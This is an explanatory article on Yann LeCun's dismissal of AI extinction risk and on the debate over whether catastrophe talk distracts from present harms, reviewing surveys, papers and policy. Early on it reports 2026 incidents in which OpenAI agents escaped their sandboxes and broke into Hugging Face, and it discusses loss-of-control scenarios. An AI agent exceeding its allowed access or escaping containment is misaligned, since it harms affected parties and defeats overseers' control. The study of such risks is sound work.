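# The claim that fear of AI catastrophe distracts from real progress, and Yann LeCun's position on AI safety

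## The dispute and the people in it

Yann LeCun is a French-American computer scientist who helped found deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on data and underlies almost all current AI. He is also the most prominent scientist to hold that AI does not threaten human survival and that warning otherwise does harm. Forlini (2026) reported on 1 October 2026, in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he does not worry "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

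LeCun is also calm about the incidents of 2026 in which AI systems escaped their operators' control. The best known came in July, when hundreds of AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. (An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools and acting on its own between instructions.) LeCun told Forlini that the agents had done exactly what OpenAI asked of them. He blamed the sandboxes, the sealed environments that should have held the agents, which he said were leaky and badly designed. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, likewise held OpenAI's management responsible. Forlini also mentions an OpenAI safety researcher who shares LeCun's low opinion of the labs' cybersecurity but considers it one of the main reasons AI may do great harm to the world.

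LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both now disagree with him about the danger of AI. Hinton, who has since won a Nobel Prize, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades at 10% to 20%. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, objected that this figure has no grounding in science. In *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026), Hinton replies that he was pointing to a serious risk rather than predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. He adds that if AI takes over, there is no second chance. The figure is a judgement, and Hinton's argument does not depend much on its exact size, because he considers any risk near it intolerable.

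Bengio's outlook has changed more. In January 2026, Goldman (2026) reported in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* that Bengio's own safety research had made him more optimistic "by a big margin". By September, according to The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*, he was calling for controls like those on nuclear arms and naming the destruction of humanity as one extreme outcome. In October, he and Hinton joined about 400 scientists in asking for an international body that would set containment standards for AI models able to hack, and record containment failures. In November, he was still warning of "huge dangers" in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. These positions can be consistent, since a person may believe both that a safe design exists and that the industry is moving too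 fast to adopt it.

### What the two sides are arguing about

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims that differ from what its makers or users intend. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) relates an example from Hinton in which someone asks an AI system to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, and the system works out that the best way is to get rid of people. Hinton grants that a really smart system would realise that its users wanted a better world to live in. But a system might understand what people meant and still pursue the literal goal. Hinton complains that present systems mainly pursue whatever goal people give them and put human well-being second.

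LeCun defends the OpenAI agents by saying that they did exactly what OpenAI had asked, and the same defence would hold for the carbon dioxide machine. If he is right, the break-in can be explained without assuming that the agents rebelled, but they may still have done something OpenAI did not want. Bengio reads the same events in the opposite way. In Yeni Şafak's *Canadian AI pioneer warns of human extinction threat*, he describes systems with goals of their own that go against their developers' intentions.

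An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. One example is a takeover by machines that left people alive but permanently unable to govern themselves. An attack that shut down a country's banks would not be existential, since the country could rebuild. Bengio uses the bank example to argue that an AI disaster can be very serious without being existential.

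Present harms are the damage that AI systems already do. For example, a fraudster clones a woman's voice and phones her mother to ask for money, or an employer's hiring software marks down women because it was trained on years of mostly male hires.

Misuse is also distinct from loss of control. In misuse, a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm; Hinton's example is Vladimir Putin giving an AI system a malicious goal. In loss of control, nobody wants the harm, but the system takes harmful steps to achieve a goal that looked innocent, and people find that they cannot stop it. The two risks need different remedies, because keeping a powerful system away from criminals does not stop it from pursuing harmful subgoals of its own. LeCun mostly disputes the fear of losing control. He called the incidents of 2026 "totally preventable", claiming that people could have kept control but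 were careless.

### LeCun's career

LeCun earned his doctorate in Paris in 1987 and then worked under Hinton in Toronto for a year. He next joined Bell Laboratories in New Jersey, where he developed convolutional neural networks in the late 1980s, according to Communications of the ACM's *Q&A*. These networks apply the same small pattern detectors to every part of an image, so they can pick out a shape wherever it appears. Banks used them to read handwritten cheques, and they later became a mainstay of computer vision. LeCun became a professor at New York University in 2003. In 2013 he joined Facebook, now Meta, to start its AI research laboratory, and he later became the company's chief AI scientist. He left at the end of 2025 and co-founded Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, or AMI Labs, which builds world models, systems that learn to predict how a situation will change. Investors put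 $1.03 billion into the company in March 2026.

### How his position developed

LeCun was already answering questions about robot takeovers in 2017. Castellanos (2017), in *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away*, reported his view that researchers were still decades from building machines that matched human intelligence, and that the Hollywood idea of robots turning on humanity was even less likely. In another interview that spring, Axios' *Facebook's Yann LeCun*, he said that AI would make everyone richer and that society must regulate it by broad public consensus.

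In 2017 LeCun argued that the machines were a long way off. In September 2019 he made an argument about motive, which would hold however clever machines became. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an article for *Scientific American*, LeCun (2019) argued that AI never had to evolve and so never acquired the survival instinct that leads to an impulse to dominate others. In the debate that followed, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied that a machine needs no such instinct to resist anyone who gets in the way of its task (The Next Web, 2019).

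The subject reached a much larger public in 2023. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed by the time The New York Times published *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed the statement, but LeCun did not.

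LeCun answered two weeks later at a Meta event in Paris. He called the threat "preposterously ridiculous", a remark that Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, set against a survey in which almost half of chief executives thought AI might destroy humanity within five to ten years. Digital Trends' *AI ‘godfather’ says fears of existential threat are overblown* quotes him calling the idea that AI would take over the world "a projection of human nature on machines", a short version of the 2019 argument. TechSpot also reported his practical answer, that if you realise a system isn't safe, you don't build it. At the same event, he predicted that large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, were a passing fad, according to Kahn (2023), in *Meta’s chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers ‘preposterous’*.

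He kept to both themes for the rest of his time at Meta. In an interview with *The Wall Street Journal* he dismissed the existential threat as "complete B.S." Digital Watch's *AI pioneer says concerns over AI are exaggerated* also recalls his advice to build something smarter than a house cat before worrying about superintelligence. When news came in November 2025 that he planned to leave, Fortune (2025) summarized his view that LLMs would never reach human-level reasoning and planning, and that world models might but could take about a decade to mature.

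In his 2026 interviews, LeCun is angrier and talks more about the damage that warnings do. In May, Fortune (2026) reported that he called the predictions of mass unemployment and extinction "extremely destructive" because a small proportion of high school students take them seriously and become depressed. He advised people not to listen to chief executives, who have an interest in exaggerating the power of what they sell. In the October interview with Forlini, he called Dario Amodei of Anthropic "deluded" and said that Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman frighten the public and hurt their own industry when they say that AI could kill everyone. De Agostini (2026), in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei*, reports from the same conversation that LeCun worries more about regulatory capture, in which powerful firms shape rules to keep out competitors, than about extinction.

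Eleven days later, in Seoul, he argued against calls to slow AI development. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), an article on a Korean news site, gives his reasons more fully than most of his interviews do. He said that present AI is not clever enough to control humanity, and that developers can fine-tune an LLM not to give dangerous answers. He also argued that progress comes gradually and in many fields at once, so no AI with superhuman powers will appear overnight. Given proper safety standards, he said, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft.

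LeCun's central position has not changed in these nine years. He holds that machines have no built-in wish to dominate, that existing ones are not clever enough to try, and that engineers will make later ones safe as they build them. His account of what existing machines can do has shifted a little. In Seoul he said that AI replays knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. That is a large exception, since OpenAI's agents did their damage in software. His emphasis on regulation has also changed. In 2017 he wanted society to regulate AI, and by 2026 he feared rules written to benefit big companies, although he still takes safety standards for granted when he compares AI with jets. The biggest change is that he once treated the fear of AI mainly as a mistake about robots and now treats it as a cause of harm.

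LeCun has his own commercial interest in the dispute, as the executive chair of a company that offers an alternative to LLMs. But he called LLMs a fad in 2023, while he worked for a company that was investing in them, and his opinion about extinction is older than that. It is hard to attribute either opinion to his later business.

### Three groups

The dispute has at least three camps, though people who follow it from a distance tend to see only two, the worried and the unworried. Much confusion comes from counting everyone who criticises talk of extinction as an ally of LeCun.

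LeCun is among those who think catastrophe is very unlikely and AI is, on the whole, a great benefit. Huang and Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning and professor emeritus at Berkeley, are close to this position, although Huang has also said that a lab that does not have control of its AI should not release it. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, Cerf (2026) reports Jordan's view that superintelligence is a science-fiction term that is harmless in idle talk but very harmful once it dominates public debate. Like LeCun, Jordan mentions the effect of this on technology and on young people.

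Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once co-led Google's team on AI ethics, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, also reject the talk of extinction, but their objection is that it draws attention away from present harms. When the 2023 Statement appeared, Gebru objected that some of the people warning of the danger had invested billions of dollars in the companies concerned. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies the social effects of AI, made a similar argument that summer. The institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023) quotes her calling much of the discussion "more rhetoric than grounded analysis".

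Gebru and Bender agree with LeCun that companies oversell large language models, and all three distrust executives who advertise the terrible power of their own products, but they agree on little else. LeCun expects AI to make people richer, doubts that it will put many of them out of work for good, and wants research to go faster. Gebru and Bender see an industry that is hurting people now, and they want governments to hold it to account. LeCun's optimism does not support the case for closer supervision of AI companies, and he could not cite Gebru and Bender to support that optimism.

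Hinton, Bengio and Russell are among the safety researchers who take catastrophe seriously. LeCun told Forlini that many people in AI safety have an agenda, which he identified as effective altruism, a philosophical movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and has focused much of its attention on AI risk. That describes some of them, but the signatories to the 2023 Statement also include a climate scientist, a former head of disarmament at the United Nations and many professors of computer science with no evident tie to the movement. The safety researchers are not hostile to AI as such. Hinton expects immense benefits in medicine and wants regulation to work like a car's steering wheel rather than its brakes. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said when the Statement came out that bias, misinformation and cyberattacks were urgent too, and that societies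 could manage several risks at once.

### The two parts of the distraction claim

LeCun and Gebru do share one form of argument, that concern about AI catastrophe takes attention, money or effort from something that deserves it more. This distraction claim has two parts.

One part of the claim is that concern about AI catastrophe displaces something else. LeCun thinks it displaces useful research, open competition and the public's peace of mind, while Gebru thinks it displaces action on present harms. Both are claims about cause and effect, so evidence can support or undermine them. For instance, it would count against Gebru's version if newspapers and legislatures gave more time to bias and fraud after 2023 than before it.

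The other part of the claim is that concern about AI catastrophe is not worth what it displaces, and showing that it displaces something does not prove this. A fire drill takes an hour out of the school day, but it can still be worthwhile, depending on how likely a fire is, how bad it would be and how much the drill helps. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is as close to zero as LeCun believes, even a modest loss to research or to the victims of present harms is too much. If it is anywhere near Hinton's 10%, people could reasonably accept much larger losses for work that reduced it.

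## Whether fear of catastrophe draws attention from present harms

The complaint that talk of extinction draws attention from the harms AI already does became common in the spring of 2023. That March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Gebru, Bender and their co-authors replied within days in a statement from DAIR (2023), the research institute that Gebru founded. They called it "dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". They wrote that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, including the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, the flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also objected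 that talk of "powerful digital minds" may lead people to hold the machine responsible for what it does, when the responsibility belongs to the company that built it.

The scientific journal *Nature* took up the complaint in an editorial that June. The AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* reproduces its central paragraphs. The editors thought doomsday talk does damage in two ways. The idea of an all-powerful machine makes governments compete to have one first, which brings investment to technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them. It also lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion while other communities have no say. Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute, told the journal that the industry's open letters were "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert in this conversation".

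*Nature*'s editors wanted the AI summit that Britain was then planning to include researchers who study AI's harms and people from the communities most exposed to them. Their editorial ended by calling "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive. *Nature on AGI risk* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes the request about the summit and criticizes the editors for dismissing the danger of advanced AI without engaging with it. Price and Connelly's *Nature and the Machines* (2023) also criticizes the editorial.

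Alex Hanna, the director of research at DAIR, and Bender describe the present harms at more length in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They mention wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that cheats workers of their wages. They argue that company laboratories cause the distraction by publishing reports about extinction, which lead regulators who trust them to prepare for imaginary scenarios. Their example is the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to President Biden in the summer of 2023, which they call toothless. Bender still held this view in May 2026, when she told the BBC that the companies' warnings were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", as quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate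 says* (2026).

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told the newspaper El País in 2024 that putting all the focus on extinction "only takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". In the same answer, she called the idea that AI might destroy humanity very unlikely and speculative. Most of these critics hold both opinions, but even if the danger is imaginary, attention to it does not necessarily leave the victims of present harms worse off.

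### Four alleged effects

Critics have made this argument mostly in interviews and opinion pieces. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) wrote it out as premises and a conclusion so that they could test it, along with two other arguments against worrying about extinction. Most of the researchers are philosophers, but at least one, Risto Uuk, works for a party to the dispute. His employer, the Future of Life Institute, published the letter that Gebru and Bender criticized.

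In Swoboda and colleagues' version of the argument, talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment in AI. It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for regulating themselves. It lets companies frame public debate around future risks, and it leads politicians to aim their legislation at future AI. A further premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI does today. The conclusion follows if the premises are true. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract from present harms.

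Funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, grew almost eightfold from 2022 to 2023, reaching $25.2 billion. But Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that fear of extinction caused the rise. They think ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation, because it excited investors and also alarmed people about where AI was heading. That seems right about investment, since ChatGPT came out half a year before the Statement on AI Risk. It is a weaker answer to what *Nature*'s editors said about competition between nations, because hearing that powerful AI could end the world might well make a government minister want it more. A richer industry could spend more on present harms as well as future ones, though nothing guarantees that it will.

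Executives are prominent in AI policy, but academics, politicians and others with no company to protect also signed the 2023 Statement. Swoboda and colleagues attribute the executives' prominence to the wealth and power they already had. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy discussions about their industries, by playing down the risks. This is a good reply to the claim that extinction talk made Sam Altman influential, but Kak's complaint was narrower. Powerful people may get a hearing anyway, but when the subject is the end of the world they are heard as experts, while someone jailed because of a faulty face-recognition system is not. Swoboda and colleagues grant that executives who lobby for self-regulation can distract from present harms, but add that executives do this in most industries and that fear of extinction gives governments more reason to regulate AI now.

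There is little evidence on either side about how companies frame the debate. Swoboda and colleagues mention that Google's chief executive called his company's biased and historically inaccurate AI images "unacceptable" in February 2024 and took the feature offline. They also mention that OpenAI whistleblowers accused the company of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety risks. A company that wanted people to talk about extinction would be unlikely to do that. The Google case tells us little about what executives choose to discuss at other times, because a company has to respond to a scandal. Swoboda and colleagues accept that companies could cause some distraction if they talked only about future systems and explicitly played down the harms of existing ones. They consider this strategy risky, because frightened voters may demand immediate regulation.

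The policy record through 2024 went against the critics. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which Silva wrote with Serena Oduro of the research institute Data & Society, argues that policy has since moved from harms to the public towards catastrophic risk, and cites documents that the governors of California and New York issued in 2025. If so, lawmakers have begun to do what the critics feared, though a new law on catastrophe displaces one on bias only if the legislature would otherwise have passed the latter.

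Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument is largely unsupported. They may have made it a little easier to reject by stating it so that it depends on all four effects together. Gebru or Hanna could drop the claim about investment, keep the one about who gets to speak, and still have a case. Swoboda and colleagues also concede that talk of extinction could cause some distraction in practice, even if not much.

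### What headlines about extinction do to their readers

The distraction claim went almost two years without a direct test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) then reported three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data so that they could not change them to fit the results.

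Hoes and Gilardi ran the first study in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one. In each study they assigned people to one of four groups. Three groups read five headlines with their opening lines. One group's headlines were about AI as a threat to human existence, another's were about its immediate harms, and the third's were about its benefits. The control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of The New York Times, so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

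Afterwards the participants rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. In the first study, participants rated AI's capability, defined as how likely they thought AI was to cause a harm or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this question mixed up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be, so in the second study they asked separately about likelihood (the chance of the outcome within ten years) and impact (how significant the outcome would be if it happened). In the third study they asked about capability, likelihood and impact.

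The headlines about extinction raised readers' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. If readers had ignored the headlines, a failure to find distraction would not be evidence that such headlines don't distract. On a ten-point scale in the third study, the rise was 0.31, but it was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses.

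If the distraction claim is right, the same headlines should lower people's ratings of present harms. The table shows the change in those ratings compared with the control group. The p-value in brackets, adjusted for the number of tests, is roughly the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

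| Rating of present harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | +0.18 (below 0.01) | not asked | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Capability, 1 to 10 | not asked | not asked | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | not asked | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | not asked | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Only one of the seven figures is negative. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction thought that present harms would matter less if they occurred, by 0.42 points out of ten. This is what one would expect if thinking about extinction made harms such as biased hiring software seem trivial, but the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Study 3, which had more participants, did not reproduce it. The figures for Study 3 imply a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points, so a small distracting effect remains possible, but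 one as large as Study 2 suggested is unlikely, at least among Americans. Study 3 included no Britons, so it could not have detected an effect specific to them.

The only clearly significant change was in the opposite direction. In Study 1, reading about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing present harms too, but this effect also shrank in Study 3 and was no longer significant. The most stable finding was that every group in Study 3 thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, thought AI was more capable of causing present harms, and rated the impact of the two about equally.

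In *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, the University of Zurich's press release about the study, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems. This claim is more cautious than the article's title and fits the evidence better. Participants read five short items once and answered questions straight away, whereas the critics worry about years of coverage. Participants could also report being very worried about everything, but attention is more limited, since time spent reading about one subject can't be spent on another.

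Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, did make people choose between messages about AI, so nobody could rate them all highly. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. The themes were jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, and for each one picked the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages.

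The theme of jobs came first, and the theme of children also did very well. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, although it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The test used only three sentences about extinction, so the result may depend partly on their wording. One badly received message about an AI therapist, for example, lowered the result for the whole theme of mental health. But the test agrees with Trippenbach and colleagues' data on internet searches. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after the 2023 Statement, and searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on young people who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots.

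If warnings of extinction hardly move the public, they are unlikely to stop people from caring about deepfakes. Trippenbach and colleagues, campaigners who take the risk of extinction seriously, conclude that others who share their concern should talk about jobs and children instead. They hope voters will then demand rules that also reduce the risk of extinction. Campaigners who followed this advice would direct attention towards present harms.

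They also point out that when the public ranks an issue low, as it does AI, officials and organised interests decide the policy. So the public's indifference to extinction is only partly reassuring. The few dozen ministers, foundation officers and heads of laboratories who set agendas and provide funding may find the subject more gripping than the average voter does.

### Laws, grants, papers and newspapers

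An experiment on opinions cannot detect whether fear of catastrophe diverts money or time from present harms. Suppose that a foundation officer with a fixed budget reads about extinction and remains as worried about biased hiring software as before. She may still give two grants to a laboratory that studies loss of control, leaving two groups that study hiring software without funding. A survey of her opinions would show no distraction. The same holds for a doctoral student choosing between thesis topics, or a parliamentary committee with time for one bill.

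Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist well known for criticizing exaggerated claims about AI, said when the Zurich study came out that he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished two versions of the worry, one about individual opinion and the other about the coalitions that influence policy. He thought events had supported neither, since campaigners on AI ethics and on AI safety had often benefited from each other's work despite their reluctance to cooperate.

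Others think the policy version is true. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) explains how it might work. Shared pictures of the future influence which risks institutions put on their agendas and which research they fund, and a picture in which general AI brings an apocalypse favours technical alignment research and global containment. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) describes a related mistake. People first suppose that AI as capable as humans might one day exist, then treat it as a given, and finally judge every other policy by whether it fits. For this reason, AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, sets its own priorities differently. Both accounts are plausible, but neither measures how strong the effect is.

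In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024), Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues criticize a "visibility gap" between the harms that researchers have documented and the subjects that governments discuss. Their examples are Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and the Hiroshima process, in which the G7 countries worked on common rules for AI. To show what those meetings neglected, they reviewed 167 papers published up to October 2023 and sorted the risks and harms into 14 categories, from discrimination and privacy violations to environmental damage.

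The review is good evidence that there are many harms and that researchers were studying them. It is weaker evidence about the agendas, because Domínguez Hernández and colleagues counted papers about harms, not what governments discussed. They still have a point about the British summit, where three of the four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects close to existential risk and the other covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers had said beforehand that they did not mean to belittle bias or misinformation, which they thought existing international processes and national governments could handle better. Swoboda and colleagues defend the choice in a similar way. They observe that an international summit on the environment tends to discuss the climate rather than the loss of local habitats, and nobody concludes that its delegates do not care about habitats. This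 defence works only if the other processes address what the summit leaves out.

Much of the counter-evidence that Swoboda and colleagues use comes from a survey published in late 2023 by Grunewald, who works on AI governance and leans towards the safety side. He found that since the warnings of that spring, Biden's executive order had dealt with present harms at length, members of Congress had introduced bills on deepfakes, privacy and workers' rights, and internet searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" had risen. He also estimated how interest in existential risk affected interest in other subjects, allowing for general interest in AI. For most subjects he could not distinguish the effect from zero. It was moderately negative for copyright and moderately positive for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, but he warned that his model left out factors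 that could affect both kinds of interest.

Funding also continued. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021, and it renewed its support for Gebru's institute with $1.1 million over two years. In November ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. This evidence rules out a sudden collapse in attention or funding, but not a slower shift, because foundations often take months to decide on a grant and the survey covers only about half a year after the warnings.

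Silva and Oduro used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences by their titles and abstracts. Silva works with Black in AI Safety & Ethics, a group that supports researchers in both fields, and she thinks that AI safety as a field has neglected racism. The share of papers on safety, which she and Oduro define as work on misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk in highly capable systems, rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, while the share on ethics stayed between 5% and 7%. Three of the conferences are devoted to ethics. At the other seven, which are technical, the share on ethics was 4.2% in 2025.

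Safety has overtaken ethics, as Silva says, but the share of ethics papers held steady. Because the ten conferences accepted almost three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020, the number of ethics papers nearly tripled. By this count, research on present harms has not shrunk, and safety must have gained its share mainly from other kinds of machine learning research. A critic can still argue that ethics would have grown faster if safety had not attracted so many young researchers and so much money. Counting papers cannot refute that argument, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the safety boom.

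Silva also found that 78% of the ethics papers discuss direct harm to society, compared with only 11% of the 2,182 safety papers, just eight of which mention race. The method explains part of this difference, because the models had to put each paper in a single category, and a paper mainly about discrimination counted as ethics by definition. A more telling finding is that 55% of the papers focused on race appeared at the three ethics conferences, which published only 2.5% of all the papers. Most machine learning researchers therefore seldom see such work at the conferences they attend.

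AI safety researchers seldom write papers with AI ethics researchers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) maps the co-authors of 6,442 papers on the two subjects from twelve conferences, and more than 80% of the collaborations are within one field. This suggests that few established researchers have left one field for the other. If the fields compete for people, it is probably for students who have not yet chosen between them.

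Silva's best evidence of neglect is the frameworks in which leading developers set out the dangerous capabilities that would oblige them to add safeguards or stop. Nearly all of these frameworks cover chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most have no trigger for discrimination, so under those, a model that treated Black job applicants worse than white ones would not set off any safeguards. Silva names two exceptions, Nvidia, whose framework covers unlawful discrimination at scale, and Cohere, which counts discriminatory outcomes among the harms of ordinary use. A company may deal with bias under another policy, but the frameworks affect which tests developers build, and Silva argues that those tests affect which research gets funded and published.

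News coverage, however, has focused mostly on harms other than extinction. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language news about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to extract 47,731 negative effects of AI from about 16,000 articles. Existential risks made up 6.7% of the total in North America and 9.0% in Europe, while risks to society accounted for about half. Paywalls and dead links kept Allaham and colleagues from reading most of the articles they had found, and newspapers with paywalls may cover AI differently from the rest. Their totals also combine the years before and after the spring of 2023, so they do not show whether coverage of bias fell when coverage of extinction rose. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) finds that journalists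 put more weight than researchers on tangible harms such as misinformation, which ranks higher in the news than in academic papers on AI risk.

The evidence differs by setting. Extinction gets a modest share of news coverage and little public concern, and research on present harms has grown in absolute terms. But extinction dominated at least one important summit, and it largely determines what the leading companies' safety frameworks cover. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review of the risks of treating AI as human, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) call the distraction claim contested. They present Domínguez Hernández's complaint alongside the Zurich experiments and leave open the effect on agendas and funding.

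### Where the worries help each other and where they compete

People have asked Bengio to stop talking about catastrophe because they thought it would leave no attention for human rights violations. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), he replies that many discussions go on at once in a democracy. He adds that people do not normally tell others to stop talking about climate change for fear of harming the campaign against child labour, or to keep quiet about preventing long-term climate change because communities must adapt to it now.

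The comparison with child labour is weak because the two campaigns rarely need the same officials or the same law. Preventing climate change and adapting to it are a closer match for the two concerns about AI, and they do compete, since both draw on limited climate budgets. But few people conclude from this that advocates of either should be silent, and they argue instead about how to divide the money.

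Bengio says he would understand why some people want him to stop if they had a strong argument that catastrophe was impossible, but he thinks they have none. He argues that, given the stakes, even a low probability deserves attention. He also says that some people inside the leading laboratories believe human-level AI may be only a few years away, and that laws and treaties can take longer than that to put in place. He adds that people's ability to control their own future is a human right. He claims his warnings would be worth making even if they drew attention away from people being harmed now. That claim depends on how likely catastrophe is, and it leaves open whether the warnings do draw attention away.

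He also argues that the quarrel between the two groups benefits the companies that want no rules at all. Both groups want regulation and public oversight to protect the public from AI companies, and both face the same lobbyists. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, a 2023 Time article by the doctoral researchers Brauner and Chan, similarly argued that work on AI's current problems could help to prevent extinction. Biden's order is the best example of an alliance between the two groups, since it gave something to each.

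Some evidence also suggests that the worries reinforce each other. Someone who learns of a new danger from AI has little reason to think the old ones are smaller. The rise in concern about present harms in the first Zurich study fits this idea, though the third study supported it only weakly. In politics, concern about present harms can instead undercut concern about catastrophe. Some people who worry about extinction complain that quarrels over bias have made "safety" a suspect word among American conservatives, and that politicians who might have listened to them no longer do. This reverse form of the distraction claim has been tested even less.

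Competition between work on present harms and work on catastrophic risks is hard to avoid when money or staff is limited. A research council can fund only so many projects, and a regulator with five engineers must decide what they will examine first. The two concerns can also call for different remedies. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of cleaning a model's training data to remove bias and abusive language. Someone worried about discrimination may want that done first, while someone worried about extinction may think it does almost nothing to reduce that risk and regard the time spent on it as lost.

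Some of the critics' requests would require much less sacrifice. *Nature*'s editors wanted the British summit to invite researchers who study AI's harms and people whom AI might hurt, and the organisers could have done that without dropping loss of control from the programme. Replacing one of the three roundtables on extreme dangers with one on discrimination or fraud would have been a real sacrifice for people who feared those extreme dangers, though anyone who thought them imaginary would have found it an easy decision.

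## Whether fear of catastrophe slows useful progress

LeCun complains that fear of catastrophe deprives people of the benefits of AI. In May 2023 he predicted a new renaissance in which everyone would work with assistants smarter than themselves, according to *AI에 인류멸종? 1초도 믿은 적 없다*, an interview in the Korean daily 중앙일보. If he is right, delaying those assistants over a false alarm would be a great loss. Legislators might restrict research out of fear, and large companies might use the alarm to win rules that shut out competitors. Frightened people might abandon their plans. Researchers might withdraw useful tools or spend years on imaginary dangers. In each case, LeCun has to show that progress suffered and that fear of catastrophe was the cause, since governments and companies also restrict AI because of hackers, foreign rivals and false information.

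### Laws on research and laws on products

In the same interview, LeCun said that consumer products need rules but that governments should not regulate the technology itself. He argued that people learn how to make AI safer by doing research on it, so delay only makes matters worse. On this view, a government may require proof that a hospital's diagnostic program works, but it should not decide which networks a laboratory may train.

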